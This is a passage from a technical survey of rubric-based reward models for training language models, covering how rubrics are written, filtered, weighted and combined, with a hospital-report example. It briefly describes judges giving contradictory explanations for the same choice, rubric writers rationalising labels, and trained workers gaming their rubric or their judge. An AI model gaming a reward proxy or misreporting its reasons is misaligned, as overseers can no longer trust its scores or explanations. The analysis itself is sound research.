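| No rubric | 76.4% |
| Rubric from a writer trained without the contrast step | 79.0% |
| Rubric from the full method | 85.8% |

The judge is the same model in all three rows, so this is good evidence that the contrast step makes rubrics better at separating the two answers. The method also needs little data, since the average was 85.6% with 1,000 training examples and 86.0% with 12,000. *Auto-Rubric* (2025) also draws its criteria from preferred and rejected answers, but without training any model's weights.

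The filter in these methods can pass a useless rubric, because a judge can pick the preferred response without help. The judge in *CDRRM* was right 76.4% of the time with no rubric. A filter using a judge that accurate would pass a blank rubric about three times in four.

### How a rubric can rationalise a label

A more serious problem arises when the model that writes the criteria is shown which answer won. Suppose the manager prefers report A because it compares this year with last year's budget, and A also happens to be shorter. A model shown that A won might write "the report is concise", which passes the filter because A is shorter. If the manager had preferred the other report, the same model could have written "the report is thorough", and that would have passed too. Any two reports differ in some way, so the model can nearly always find a criterion that fits the label, whether or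 not that criterion affected the choice.

An example in *CDRRM* shows how closely such criteria can follow the losing answer. A user asks for an executive summary of a company, and the rejected answer has headings and bullet points and breaks off mid-sentence. The rubric's two hard rules are that the summary must not stop mid-sentence and must not contain headings or bullet points that the user didn't request. The first rule is reasonable but useless for comparing answers that all end properly, and the second would penalise a good summary with a few headings.

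The writer in *OpenRubrics* learns from these rubrics but sees only the task, so it can't know that one answer will break off or that another will be too long. It can only learn which faults losing answers tended to have in the training data. If reports with appendices often lost, it may add "no appendix" to financial rubrics. The training formula in *CDRRM* instead gives the writer both answers as input, which makes it easier to write criteria that separate them. But such a rubric can't be written until the reports exist, so the manager can't approve it in advance and a worker can't follow it.

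ReVeR takes the opposite approach. Its teacher, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes a rubric from the task alone and then scores each answer separately. The researchers look at the label only after scoring, and keep the example if the preferred answer scored higher. Of 41,388 pairs, 73.2% passed. In most of the pairs that failed, the rejected answer scored higher, and about a fifth of the failures were ties. Two of the researchers behind *OpenRubrics* wrote this paper, so its criticism of contrast comes from people who helped develop that method.

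Passing the filter is stronger evidence that a criterion matters to the stakeholder when the teacher writes the criteria before seeing the answers. Suppose half of all candidate criteria matter. If the teacher writes them without seeing the answers, a criterion that matters might pass 90% of the time and an irrelevant one 50%, so about 64% of the criteria that pass would matter. If the teacher fits the criteria to the label, both kinds might pass 95% of the time, and only half of those that pass would matter.

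*Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* uses F1 to compare generated rubrics with ones that experts wrote from the task alone. F1 combines the share of expert criteria that a rubric covers with the share of the rubric's own criteria that match an expert's. On instruction-following tasks, ReVeR scores 46.3 after imitating its teacher, compared with 32.2 for the rubric writer from *OpenRubrics*. On general chat, the scores are 32.1 and 22.8.

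Several things besides the order of steps could explain part of the gap. The two writers had different teachers and started from different models. ReVeR's prompt also includes examples from the benchmark that supplies the expert rubrics. The test excludes those tasks, but the examples may still help ReVeR's criteria match the experts' style. Even the better F1 scores are low, so both writers miss much of what experts ask for.

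### Reinforcement learning on experts' choices

Imitation, with or without sight of the answers, teaches a rubric writer to copy a teacher's rubrics. Reinforcement learning can instead reward the writer for producing its own rubrics that rank answers correctly. Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) do this for long research reports in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, which makes their study the closest to the hospital example. Sixteen experts compared 5,651 pairs of reports. Three experts labelled each pair, and the majority decided the label.

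The rubric writer produces weighted criteria. A large judge model scores each report from 1 to 10 on every criterion, and the report's total is the weighted average. The reward is +1 if the preferred report has a strictly higher total and −1 otherwise. This is ReVeR's reward on a different scale, and GRPO's normalisation would make the two equivalent if the reward had no other terms. Lv and colleagues add a penalty for invalid formatting and a language model's rating of the rubric's logic, coverage and relevance.

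They report how often each kind of rubric put the preferred report first on held-out pairs, with Qwen3-30B-A3B as the writer in every row but the first:

| Source of the rubric | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One general rubric written by people | 48.8% |
| Prompting the untrained writer | 58.5% |
| Imitating rubrics by GPT-5 | 59.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, language model's rating of the rubric | 61.5% |
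| Reinforcement learning, experts' preferences | 64.8% |
| Reinforcement learning, all terms combined | 65.7% |

The general rubric did no better than chance, which supports writing a new one for each task. Experts' preferences helped more than a language model's ratings of rubric quality. The last improvement, 0.9 points, is too small to mean much because it amounts to about five of the roughly 565 pairs in the test set.

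An accuracy of 65.7% is better than it sounds because the pairs were hard. Reviewers and a language model had kept only the best two reports for each query before the experts compared them. Any two experts agreed on only 71.4% of pairs. Lv and colleagues treat that figure as a practical upper limit on accuracy and conclude that their rubric writer has closed most of the gap to it.

The limit is probably higher than 71.4%, because a majority of three is easier to predict than a single vote. If every pair were equally hard, an agreement rate of 71.4% would mean that each expert picks the more popular report about 83% of the time. A model that always picked the more popular report would then match the majority on about 92% of pairs. The limit is 71.4% only if experts all agree on some pairs and are equally likely to pick either report on the rest. The actual limit is likely between 71.4% and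 92%, which leaves more room for improvement than the paper suggests.

### What the reward did to ReVeR's rubrics

After imitation, ReVeR's writer also went through reinforcement learning, on 7,118 preference pairs with five rubrics for each. The judge stayed fixed, so every change comes from the rubrics:

| Measure | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy, 11 test sets | 68.1% | 69.1% |
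| Match with expert criteria (F1), chat | 32.1 | 27.0 |
| Match with expert criteria (F1), instruction following | 46.3 | 38.1 |
| Share of criteria that are hard rules, instruction following | 66.1% | 52.5% |
| Tied pairs, instruction following | 4.1% | 1.4% |

After training, the rubrics were slightly better at picking the preferred answer but clearly worse at listing what experts would ask for. The researchers trained each model only once, so the one-point gain in accuracy could be partly luck, but the drop in agreement with experts is much larger and appears on both kinds of task.

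This fits the incentive in the opening example. Two answers that meet the same hard rules tie unless a principle separates them, so the rubric writer replaced hard rules with principles. The criteria that disappeared included plain requirements, such as writing the whole response in Spanish. The new principles were more generic, and the share of chat criteria containing the word "accurately" rose from 1.9% to 7.2%.

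Breaking ties this way produced unreliable decisions. On the instruction-following tasks, the rubrics after reinforcement learning picked the right answer in 77.1% of the pairs that hard rules decided, but in only 46.5% of those that principles decided. The second figure is slightly below chance, but these decisions still raise the accuracy score because a tie counts as an error.

This kind of training could produce a rubric that predicts the hospital manager's choices a little better but no longer mentions a section she requires. She would notice the omission when reading the rubric, but someone who looked only at preference accuracy would see an improvement.

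### Training the judge as well

So far the judge has stayed fixed while the writer learns by reinforcement. A weak judge may misapply a good criterion and give the rubric a reward of 0, which limits what the writer can learn. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains both the writer and the judge. The judge reads the task, a rubric and two answers, and picks a winner. Both receive a reward of 1 when that choice matches the label.

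Updating the rubric writer and the judge at the same time is unstable because each one's reward depends on how the other currently behaves. Suppose the current judge picks the right report 70% of the time when the rubric has a row for the budget comparison, and 60% of the time when it doesn't. The update makes the writer more likely to produce the first rubric. But if the judge starts accepting any mention of last year as a comparison in the same step, the first rubric's success rate might drop to 55%, and the writer will have moved towards what is now the worse rubric. The judge's training is unstable too, because it is learning to apply rubrics that the writer is about to stop producing.

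Xu and colleagues avoid this by alternating between training the judge and training the writer. They freeze the writer, store one rubric for each pair, and train the judge on those rubrics. Then they freeze the judge, train the writer, and repeat.

They also use a variance calculation to argue that the judge should go first. When the rubric $r$ is fixed and the judge is right with probability $p(r)$, the noise in the judge's update is

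$$p(r)\,(1 - p(r))\,\lVert u_j \rVert^2,$$

where $u_j$ is the change in the judge's parameters that would make its choice more probable. In the writer's turn, the noise is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p(r)(1 - p(r))\,\lVert u_r \rVert^2\big] + \text{Var}\big(p(r)\,u_r\big),$$

where $u_r$ is the corresponding change for the writer. The first term has the same form as the judge's. The second arises because the writer samples different rubrics, which succeed at different rates and pull its parameters in different directions. If the writer's updates aren't too small compared with the judge's, its turn is noisier, and a well-trained judge at least makes the reward more dependable. The theorem compares the two turns of the alternating method with each other, so it supports the order of training but doesn't prove that alternating beats updating both together.

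With Qwen3-8B for both models and training data from *OpenRubrics*, the average over the same ten test sets rose from 70.1% to 74.8%. The average was lower when the writer was trained first (72.4%) and when a bonus that made the judge address every criterion was removed (72.6%).

Most of both drops comes from one test set, the part of RewardBench 2 that covers precise instructions. Accuracy there fell from 41.9% to 24.4% when the writer went first, and to 25.6% without the bonus. Over the other nine test sets, the average drops were only about 0.8 and 0.6 points. The order and the bonus seem to matter much more for checking exact constraints than for other tasks.

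Another weakness of rewarding both models for the same label is that the judge doesn't have to apply the criteria as written. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* gives an example involving this judge. A user wants a response containing the letter p at least 15 times. One answer has 16 and the other has 13, and the rubric correctly includes the requirement. The judge preferred the answer with 13 every time. When it saw the answers in one order, it wrote that only that answer had enough p's. When the order was reversed, it wrote that neither did but that the same answer came closer. The judge gave different explanations for the same choice, so a reader can't rely on them to learn why the answer won. ReVeR's judge counted the letters with a short program and chose correctly in all six runs.

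When two models train together, a label that neither can influence gives some protection. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* trains the rubric writer to rank attempts that verifiably succeeded above attempts that failed. Without such a label, the writer could learn to write criteria that match whatever the solver already does, and the solver could learn to satisfy them, while the real success rate stayed flat. The hospital could use verified outcomes for the revenue totals, because it can check them against the accounts. It has no such check for whether the manager can act on a recommendation, so it still needs her preferences there.

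### Letting the judge reject a rubric

Even a trained writer will sometimes produce a bad rubric, and a judge that follows it may do worse than one with no rubric. *C2* (Kawabata and Sugawara, 2026) measured this effect on 300 difficult pairs. Each model wrote five rubrics per pair, and GPT-5 rated them. A judge based on Qwen3-8B was right 61.0% of the time with no rubric, 74.7% with a highly rated one and 49.3% with a poorly rated one. A rubric picked at random made little difference, at 62.4%.

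Part of the effect comes from how the rubrics were rated. GPT-5 rated them on how well they distinguished the preferred answer from the rejected one, so highly rated rubrics already pointed towards the right choice. The fall below 61.0% is still a useful warning, because it shows that the judge will follow a bad rubric even when it would have chosen correctly without one.

Their system, C2, trains the writer to avoid such rubrics and the judge to reject them. It first measures how much each rubric shifts the judge. If the judge gives the preferred answer a probability $p$, its margin is $m = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, which is positive when the judge favors that answer. A rubric counts as helpful if it raises the margin above both 0 and the margin without a rubric, and as misleading if it lowers the margin below both.

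Suppose the judge gives the manager's preferred report a probability of 0.6 without a rubric, for a margin of 0.41. A rubric that raises the probability to 0.8 (a margin of 1.39) is helpful, and one that lowers it to 0.3 (a margin of −0.85) is misleading. A rubric that lowers it to 0.55 (a margin of 0.20) is neither, because the probability is still above 0.5. C2 keeps the most helpful and the most misleading of the 16 rubrics for each pair.

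The writer is then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better of two texts more probable relative to the worse one. The judge is trained with GRPO to label each rubric helpful or misleading before it picks a winner. After training, if the judge labels a rubric misleading, the system discards it and decides without a rubric.

Kawabata and Sugawara started from 5,000 preference pairs and averaged accuracy over four benchmarks and three training runs:

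| Method | Tulu3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge trained without rubrics | 55.0% | 74.7% |
| Same judge, rubrics from the untrained model | 52.8% | 75.6% |
| C2 | 58.3% | 78.5% |
| Judge trained without rubrics, rubrics from Qwen3-32B | 70.4% | 78.4% |

With Qwen3-8B, C2 matched the result of using a rubric writer four times as large. With the weaker Tulu3-8B, it gained about three points, compared with about fifteen from better outside rubrics. Rejecting bad rubrics can't make up for a writer that rarely produces good ones. C2 also differs from the first two rows in both its writer and its judge, so we can't tell from these figures how much the option to reject contributes.

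Rationalisation is a particular risk in C2 because the writer sees both answers, in training and in use, and learns from whichever rubric moved the judge furthest towards the label. It could decide which answer is better and then write questions that only that answer satisfies. This could improve accuracy if the writer is good at picking the better answer, but the rubric would justify a choice already made instead of setting a standard beforehand. Whenever the judge discards a rubric, the manager gets a decision with no criteria, which removes her main reason to prefer a rubric to a direct reward model.

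### What a pair cannot teach

None of these methods rewards the rubric writer for including a criterion that both outputs meet or both fail, however much the stakeholder cares about it. If both financial reports have correct revenue totals, for example, a row for the totals adds the same amount to each score and can't affect which report scores higher.

The way researchers choose pairs can make this worse. Lv and colleagues removed reports with obvious factual errors before the experts saw them, so that the rubric writer would learn finer distinctions from the remaining pairs. A row about such errors would therefore have done little to help a rubric identify the preferred report. A worker trained on those rubrics may well make such errors, and the rubrics may not catch them.

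The same blind spot limits what an experiment in *CDRRM* can show. The researchers deleted a few criteria from each rubric in an existing dataset and retrained the judge. Accuracy changed by at most 0.42 points from a baseline of 95.65%, and *CDRRM* concludes that many of the criteria were redundant. The criteria may have been redundant for predicting those choices. But a criterion that both answers satisfy would also look redundant in this test, and it could be the one that matters most when a later answer fails it.

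A reward that doesn't depend on the pair can fill some of the gap. In the study by Lv and colleagues, a language model considers coverage when it rates rubrics, so it can credit a row for revenue totals even when both reports get them right. Adding this rating barely changed preference accuracy, but that measure couldn't have shown most of the benefit.

A preference pair also doesn't show how strong the preference is, and it only loosely constrains the weights, as the section on collecting evidence explained. The reward has both limits, since a rubric gets the same reward whether it puts the preferred report ahead by one point or by sixty. The margins in C2 don't show the strength of the preference either, because they measure the judge's confidence.

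More pairs for the same task would determine the weights more precisely, but these datasets typically have one pair per task, so the writer has to learn sensible weights from patterns across thousands of tasks. Most of the systems avoid this problem by not using weights. The judges in *OpenRubrics*, *CDRRM*, C2 and the alternating method read the criteria and pick a winner without adding up points. ReVeR produces a score for each output, but every hard rule counts the same, which is why a missing section and wrong revenue totals cancelled out in the opening example. Only the writer that Lv and colleagues trained chooses a weight for each criterion.

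The rubric writer can also learn only the experts' average preferences, because each label in the study is a majority vote among them. It receives only the query, so if two hospital managers sent the same request, and one cared most about accuracy and the other about recommendations, the writer would have no basis for giving them different weights.

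## Setting the weights and combining the scores

The hospital rubric gives revenue totals 20 points and formatting 5, but most of the systems that learn criteria from preference pairs don't produce weights. Anyone who wants to combine those criteria into a single score has to get the weights from somewhere else.

| Source of the weights | What it takes | What the weights reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | Nothing | How many rows each topic has |
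| Stated directly | A person or model gives each row points or a label | That judge's sense of importance |
| Comparisons of criteria | A judge says which of two criteria matters more, for many pairs | The judge's order of importance |
| Fitted to preferences or outcomes | Many labelled outputs | Whatever predicts the labels |
| Corrected for correlation | Verifier scores for several outputs | How much separate information each row adds |

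### Why equal weights are hard to beat

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Robyn Dawes, 1979) examined forecasts of outcomes such as students' grades in graduate school. Dawes compared experts' forecasts with weighted sums of predictors the experts had chosen, such as test scores and earlier grades. Some sums used regression weights and others used equal weights. Equal weights beat the experts, and on several datasets they also beat regression weights on new cases.

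Part of the reason is that regression weights pick up accidents of the sample. Another part is that changing the weights often barely changes the ranking. If $K$ criteria are uncorrelated and their scores vary equally, the correlation between a weighted total and an equally weighted one is

$$r = \frac{\sum_k w_k}{\sqrt{K \sum_k w_k^2}}.$$

For the nine weights of the hospital rubric, $r$ is 0.92. If the two totals are roughly normally distributed, they put about 88% of pairs of reports in the same order. Reports that score well on one criterion also tend to score well on others, which brings the two totals closer. If the correlation between every two criteria is 0.3, $r$ rises to 0.98 and the totals agree on the order of about 94% of pairs.

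The remaining pairs may be the ones the manager cares about most. In the opening example, the report with correct revenue totals beat the one with wrong totals by 84 to 80. Equal weights reverse that order, giving the report with correct totals an average of 0.84 and the one with wrong totals 0.89.

The argument for equal weights is weaker when reports that score higher on one criterion tend to score lower on another, as can happen when a worker with a length limit cuts explanations to make room for recommendations. For two criteria with weights of 2 and 1, a correlation of −0.5 lowers $r$ from 0.95 to 0.87. Dawes also rescaled his predictors so that they varied equally, whereas a rubric usually adds the verifiers' scores without rescaling them. Equal weights also favour the topics that the rubric splits into the most rows. With enough labelled reports of the same kind, regression weights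 would be less affected by chance patterns in the sample and could perform better than equal weights.

### Comparing criteria in pairs

Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Not All Criteria Matter* that asking a language model to state the weights barely improves on equal weights. Their method, Importance-Aware Criteria Weighting (ICW), instead asks GPT-4.1 which criterion in each pair should carry more weight for a given request, or whether neither should. The model answers twice, with the criteria in opposite orders, and its preference counts only if the two answers agree.

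ICW enters the answers in a matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is a fixed ratio $\alpha$ if criterion $i$ matters more than criterion $j$, $1/\alpha$ if it matters less, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the model ranks revenue totals (A) above recommendations (B), and both above formatting (C). With a ratio of 2, the matrix is

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1 & 2 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

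The weights are the principal eigenvector of this matrix, the positive vector $w$ for which $Mw = \lambda_{\max} w$. With three criteria, each weight is proportional to the cube root of the product of the entries in its row. The cube roots are 1.59, 1 and 0.63, and dividing them by their sum gives weights of about 0.49, 0.31 and 0.20.

A's weight is 1.6 times B's and 2.5 times C's, although the matrix has a ratio of 2 for both. No weights could match all three comparisons, because if A had twice the weight of B, and B twice the weight of C, then A would have four times the weight of C, not twice. The eigenvector is a compromise between the three ratios.

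The same calculation provides a consistency check, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s. $\lambda_{\max}$ equals $K$ when the comparisons are perfectly consistent and is larger otherwise. ICW computes $(\lambda_{\max} - K)/(K - 1)$ and divides it by the average for random matrices of the same size, which is 0.58 for three criteria. The result is the consistency ratio, which is about 0.05 for the matrix above. If the model had ranked A above B, B above C and C above A, the ratio would be 0.43 and the three weights would be equal. When the ratio exceeds a threshold, the model judges every pair again, given its earlier answers and reasons, and ICW keeps the new matrix if it is more consistent.

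The check also penalises rankings that contain no contradiction. If $\alpha$ is 5, the order A, B, C has a consistency ratio of 0.25, well above Saaty's usual limit of 0.1. Yang and colleagues acknowledge the problem and prove that the eigenvector still puts the criteria in the right order whenever the judgments form a ranking. The sizes of the weights, however, depend on $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 5$, they are 0.69, 0.23 and 0.08. Someone has to choose $\alpha$, because the comparisons record only which criterion matters more.

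To test the method, Yang and colleagues removed the weights from existing rubrics and measured how often the new score put the preferred answer first. Every method used the same criteria and yes/no verdicts, so only the weights differed. The "importance levels" column follows Gunjal and colleagues, who used labels such as "essential" instead of numbers.

| Benchmark | Equal | Stated directly | Importance levels | ICW |
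|---|---|---|---|---|
| RubricBench | 77.1% | 77.8% | 78.2% | 79.5% |
| ResearchQA | 58.3% | 58.9% | 60.4% | 61.2% |
| JudgeBench | 76.2% | 77.0% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
| RM-Bench, chat | 74.0% | 73.1% | 76.0% | 76.9% |
| RewardBench, hard chat | 80.5% | 80.2% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| RewardBench 2, precise instructions | 72.0% | 72.3% | 74.6% | 76.2% |
| Average | 73.0% | 73.2% | 74.5% | 75.7% |

The improvements over equal weights are consistent but small, as expected from Dawes's argument. Accuracy on JudgeBench fell from 78.3% to 75.8% when the model compared all the pairs in a single answer instead of one pair at a time.

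Yang and colleagues tuned the ratio and the consistency threshold for each benchmark, and they don't describe using separate data to do so. The tuning could account for ICW's narrowest leads, such as 0.2 points over importance levels on hard chat. It is less likely to explain the gain over equal weights, because every ratio they tested from 2 upwards beat the strongest rival method on average over four of the benchmarks.

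The choice of verifier affected accuracy much more than the choice of weights. With equal weights, accuracy on JudgeBench was 58.9% with GPT-4.1-mini as the verifier and 80.2% with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Someone with a limited budget would usually gain more from a better verifier, especially because ICW needs 72 answers from the model for a rubric with nine criteria and 132 for one with twelve.

The weights also affected training. Yang and colleagues trained three small models with GRPO on the same rubrics and measured how often a judge preferred their answers to reference answers on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, after a correction for length:

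| Worker | Before training | Equal weights | ICW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30.1% | 33.8% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.1% | 43.7% | 46.4% |

ICW also scored best on nearly all the other measures. But GPT-4.1 both set the weights and judged the final answers, so some of the advantage may come from teaching the workers to give answers that GPT-4.1 rates highly.

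The weights in these experiments reflect GPT-4.1's reading of the request. It is instructed to use only the request and the rubric, and never to guess at human preferences. If the hospital manager's request doesn't mention how much she hates wrong figures, the comparisons can't reflect it. She could answer the same questions herself, though nine criteria would require 36 comparisons. The wording would suit her reasonably well because it asks which failure should lose more credit, which is closer to swing weighting than a general question about importance would be.

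### Nominal and effective weights

Weights that match the manager's priorities exactly can still have the wrong effect when verifiers supply the scores. A criterion's effective weight is its assigned weight times the gain, which is the difference between the verifier's average scores for cases that meet the criterion and cases that don't. Suppose revenue totals have a weight of 0.6 and tone has 0.4, but the gain is 0.5 for totals and 0.9 for tone. The effective weights are then 0.30 and 0.36, so tone counts for more than totals.

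Fan and colleagues tested how much the choice of weights matters on PointRubric, a benchmark whose official weights are 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones. They compared equal, official and learned weights in ten settings, combining two judge models with five ways of transforming the scores. They measured the share of answer groups in which every pair was in the right order.

Official weights lowered this share in four settings, raised it in four and left it unchanged in two, even though they also defined the right order in this experiment and so were correct by construction. The differences are small. If the smallest change in the results, 0.19 points, corresponds to one group, the four drops amount to between two and five groups out of about 520.

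Learned weights did better than equal weights in nine of the ten settings and 0.19 points worse in the other. To produce them, Fan and colleagues trained a network with only 609 parameters to rank answers in the reference order. The network takes the judge's scores and the type of each criterion as input and outputs one weight per criterion. Because the weights depend on the scores, a criterion with a small gap can get extra weight. The weights therefore combine the importance of each criterion with the judge's scoring habits, so the manager couldn't read her priorities from them, and a new judge would need new weights.

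Rescaling every criterion to the same gap, a seemingly simpler remedy, made rankings worse with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge, as it did with the weaker Mistral-7B. The share of groups in the right order fell from 84.9% to 79.1% on PointRubric and from 37.0% to 22.0% on a second dataset, RubricHub-6.

A breakdown of the score difference between two answers $i$ and $j$ explains why. With $K$ equally weighted criteria,

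$$R_i - R_j = \frac{\bar{\Delta}\,(S_i - S_j)}{K} + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (\Delta_k - \bar{\Delta})(Y_{ik} - Y_{jk}) + E_{ij}.$$

$S_i$ is the number of criteria that answer $i$ meets, and $Y_{ik}$ is 1 if it meets criterion $k$ and 0 if not. $\Delta_k$ is the gap for criterion $k$, $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average gap, and $E_{ij}$ is noise. The first term favours the answer that meets more criteria. The second depends on which criteria each answer meets, and it favours the better answer if the judge has wide gaps on the criteria that only that answer meets. On PointRubric, Mistral-7B ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when the second term favoured the better answer and 86.4% when it favoured the worse one.

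Rescaling the scores to make the gaps equal removes the second term but enlarges the noise. If the judge's scores for totals and tone both have noise of about 0.2, stretching the gap for totals from 0.5 to 1 doubles its noise to 0.4, while the noise for tone rises only to 0.22. Rescaling also removes the second term where it was helping.

### Clipping extreme scores

Fan and colleagues propose limiting how much any one criterion can move the total. Their judge's score for a criterion is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability of answering "yes" and its probability of answering "no". These scores have no upper or lower limit, so one very confident verdict can outweigh several ordinary ones.

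Dual-Center Clipping pools all the answers' scores on every criterion for a single task. It sorts these scores and splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that keeps scores closest to the median of their own cluster. It then uses the two medians as limits and moves any score outside them to the nearer one.

Suppose report A meets two of three criteria and report B meets only the third:

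| Criterion | A, original | B, original | A, clipped | B, clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue totals match | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Actionable recommendations | 4 | −4 | 4 | −4 |
| Professional tone | −6 | 20 | −5 | 5 |
| Total | 3 | 11 | 4 | −4 |

The low cluster is −6, −5 and −4, and the high cluster is 4, 5 and 20, so the limits are −5 and 5. B has the higher total before clipping because the judge is extremely confident about B's tone, but A has the higher total after clipping.

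With equal weights, clipping raised the share of groups ranked correctly in all four combinations of judge and dataset. The gain ranged from 0.5 points for Qwen3.6-27B on PointRubric to 5.1 points for the same judge on RubricHub-6. Almost all of the gain came from the upper limit. Clipping at both ends ranked 1,007 of the 1,964 groups correctly, and clipping only from above ranked 1,004 correctly.

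The effect on training was larger. Fan and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on writing tasks with GRPO, using three random seeds for each kind of score. The model's average WritingBench score, on a scale from 10 to 100, rose from 43.3 before training to 45.8 with the original scores, 48.5 with the judge's probabilities and 52.2 with clipping. The standard deviations across seeds were below 0.5, so variation between runs is unlikely to explain the gap.

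The hospital rubric already limits each row to scores between 0 and 1, so it needs clipping less. Probabilities have limits too, but most end up very close to 0 or 1, which loses the judge's finer distinctions. Clipping preserves more of these distinctions, but it makes a report's score depend on the other reports in its group. This works for GRPO, which only compares reports within a group. The manager, however, couldn't compare a clipped score from this quarter with one from last quarter.

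### Fitting the weights to outcomes

The case for fitting weights is strongest when there are many labelled examples of one task and the labels are reliable. Yao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had both in *Before the Rollout Ends*. They study coding agents, which can work for a long time before a test suite shows whether their program is correct. They have a strong model compare successful and unsuccessful attempts at a task and write a weighted rubric for it, then use the rubric to predict the result of an unfinished attempt.

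The model usually found useful criteria but tended to give too much weight to secondary behaviour and too little to the main way of failing the task. Yao and colleagues kept the criteria and searched for weights that ranked attempts in the order of their test results. On 3,410 held-out pairs, accuracy rose from 66.4% to 72.9%. This gain is larger than any that ICW achieved over equal weights, but it is measured against the model's own weights, which equal weights might have beaten.

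The hospital manager can't easily supply such data. A quarterly report has no test suite, and she would have to compare many versions of it before the nine weights stabilized. Fitted weights also reflect how well each criterion predicts the outcome. If successful coding attempts tend to be short, a brevity criterion could get a large weight even if nobody cares about brevity. That is fine for predicting test results, but using those weights to train a worker may reward brevity in place of correct code.

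### Reading weights from the pattern of scores

Correcting for correlation requires no labels and reduces double counting when several rows reward nearly the same thing. RRD, a rubric-writing method from 2026, uses a verifier's verdicts on several sampled answers to lower the weight of criteria that tend to pass and fail together. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, its weights averaged 74.7% over the six benchmarks, second to ICW, even though they don't reflect how important each criterion is.

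Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, also consider how well each criterion separates the answers. The worker writes eight answers to a task, and a judge compares every two of them on every criterion. The eight win rates on a criterion form a column of numbers, which the method stretches to run from 0 to 1. The criterion's weight is then proportional to

$$d_k = \sigma_k \sum_{\ell \neq k} (1 - \rho_{k\ell}),$$

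where $\sigma_k$ is the standard deviation of its column and $\rho_{k\ell}$ is the correlation between columns $k$ and $\ell$.

Suppose the columns for revenue totals, consistent figures and tone have the same standard deviation. The first two, which both measure accuracy, have a correlation of 0.8, and tone is uncorrelated with either. The formula gives each accuracy criterion about 27% of the weight and tone about 45%. Lowering the weights of the accuracy criteria makes sense if both describe the same fault. But the same scores could also arise because careful workers get both right, in which case the manager has separate reasons to value each.

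A criterion's spread doesn't measure its importance either. If all eight reports have correct totals, the formula gives totals no weight. This doesn't affect how those eight are ranked, because they all score the same on totals. But if one report in eight has wrong totals, $\sigma_k$ is 0.33, compared with 0.5 for a criterion that half the reports meet. Totals then get less weight than that criterion, even if wrong totals are the one fault the manager would never accept.

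Shen and colleagues therefore mix these weights with importance weights from 1 to 3, which a model assigned when it wrote the rubric. A least-squares rule sets the proportions for each group of answers. After training with the mixed weights, Qwen3-8B averaged 63.0 across four benchmarks, compared with 60.2 for the importance weights alone. Multiplying the two sets of weights gave 60.0.

It isn't clear that the mixed weights would help an ordinary rubric, because MatrixReward doesn't add up the scores. It builds two imaginary answers, one with the group's best result on every criterion and one with the worst, and rewards an answer by

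$$r = \frac{D^-}{D^+ + D^-},$$

where $D^+$ and $D^-$ are its distances from the best and the worst. With the same mixed weights in a plain sum, the average was only 59.8. Shen and colleagues don't report the importance weights in a plain sum of win rates, which is the comparison that would show what the mixing adds. The same model also served as the judge in training and in the final evaluation.

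### Weights that change during training

Fixed weights have a drawback in training. A criterion that the worker has already mastered keeps its share of the reward, while the ones it still fails get no extra emphasis. Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, adjust the weights after each stage of training on medical tasks. Because any single criterion provides few errors to learn from, they pool criteria from different tasks into groups. A group shares a severity level (nice-to-have, should-have, must-have or something to avoid) and a label for how its criteria change when one fact in the request changes. Each criterion's weight is

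$$w_k = \omega_h\, e^{\tau_g}, \qquad \tau_g \leftarrow \tau_g + \eta\,(L_g - \bar{L}),$$

where $\omega_h$ is the base weight for the severity level, $L_g$ is the group's error rate, $\bar{L}$ is the average error rate and $\eta$ is the step size.

Suppose correct totals are a must-have with a base weight of 20, and recommendations are a should-have with a base weight of 10. The worker fails on totals in 10% of reports and on recommendations in 60%, so the average error rate is 35%. With $\eta = 1$, the weights become 15.6 and 12.8. Another step with the same error rates would give 12.1 and 16.5, so recommendations would count for more than correct totals. Fan and Yoon prevent such reversals by keeping the severity levels in order among criteria with the same label. Even so, a ratio that started at 2 to 1 can shrink to almost 1 to 1.

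Their system also rewrites unclear criteria during training. Freezing both the weights and the wording lowered the scores of their 4-billion-parameter models by 3.2 points on HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical conversations, and by 4.4 points on a benchmark of dental X-rays. Adjusting the weights helped more than rewriting the criteria on the X-rays, but less on the conversations. Each result comes from a single training run.

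Fan and Yoon then trained a fresh model with the final version of the rubric and no further changes:

| Training | HealthBench-Hard | Dental X-rays |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 20.6 |
| Ordinary GRPO, original rubric | 10.6 | 23.2 |
| Final rubric, held fixed | 9.0 | 21.8 |
| Full method, changing rubric | 13.0 | 26.4 |

The final rubric recovered only 5% of the full method's gain on the conversations and 21% on the X-rays. It also did slightly worse than ordinary training with the original rubric. So the final weights don't seem to be a better description of a good medical answer. They suit a worker that has already learned the earlier lessons, much as a teacher might spend the last week of a course on whatever the class still gets wrong.

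This shift in emphasis has some theoretical support. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell showed that a proxy should cover the attributes that currently yield the most utility for the resources spent on them. But a high error rate is a poor guide to which attributes those are, because a worker may keep failing a criterion for lack of data, which extra weight won't supply.

The changing weights and those from score patterns both depend on what the worker produces, so neither can represent the manager's priorities. The hospital can still use them in training if it uses the manager's weights to choose between finished reports and check progress. Suppose training with shifted weights produces many more actionable recommendations but slightly more wrong totals. The score with the shifted weights may rise while the score with her weights falls, and only the second score would show that the reports have become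 worse for her.

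## Testing whether the rubric tracks the stakeholder

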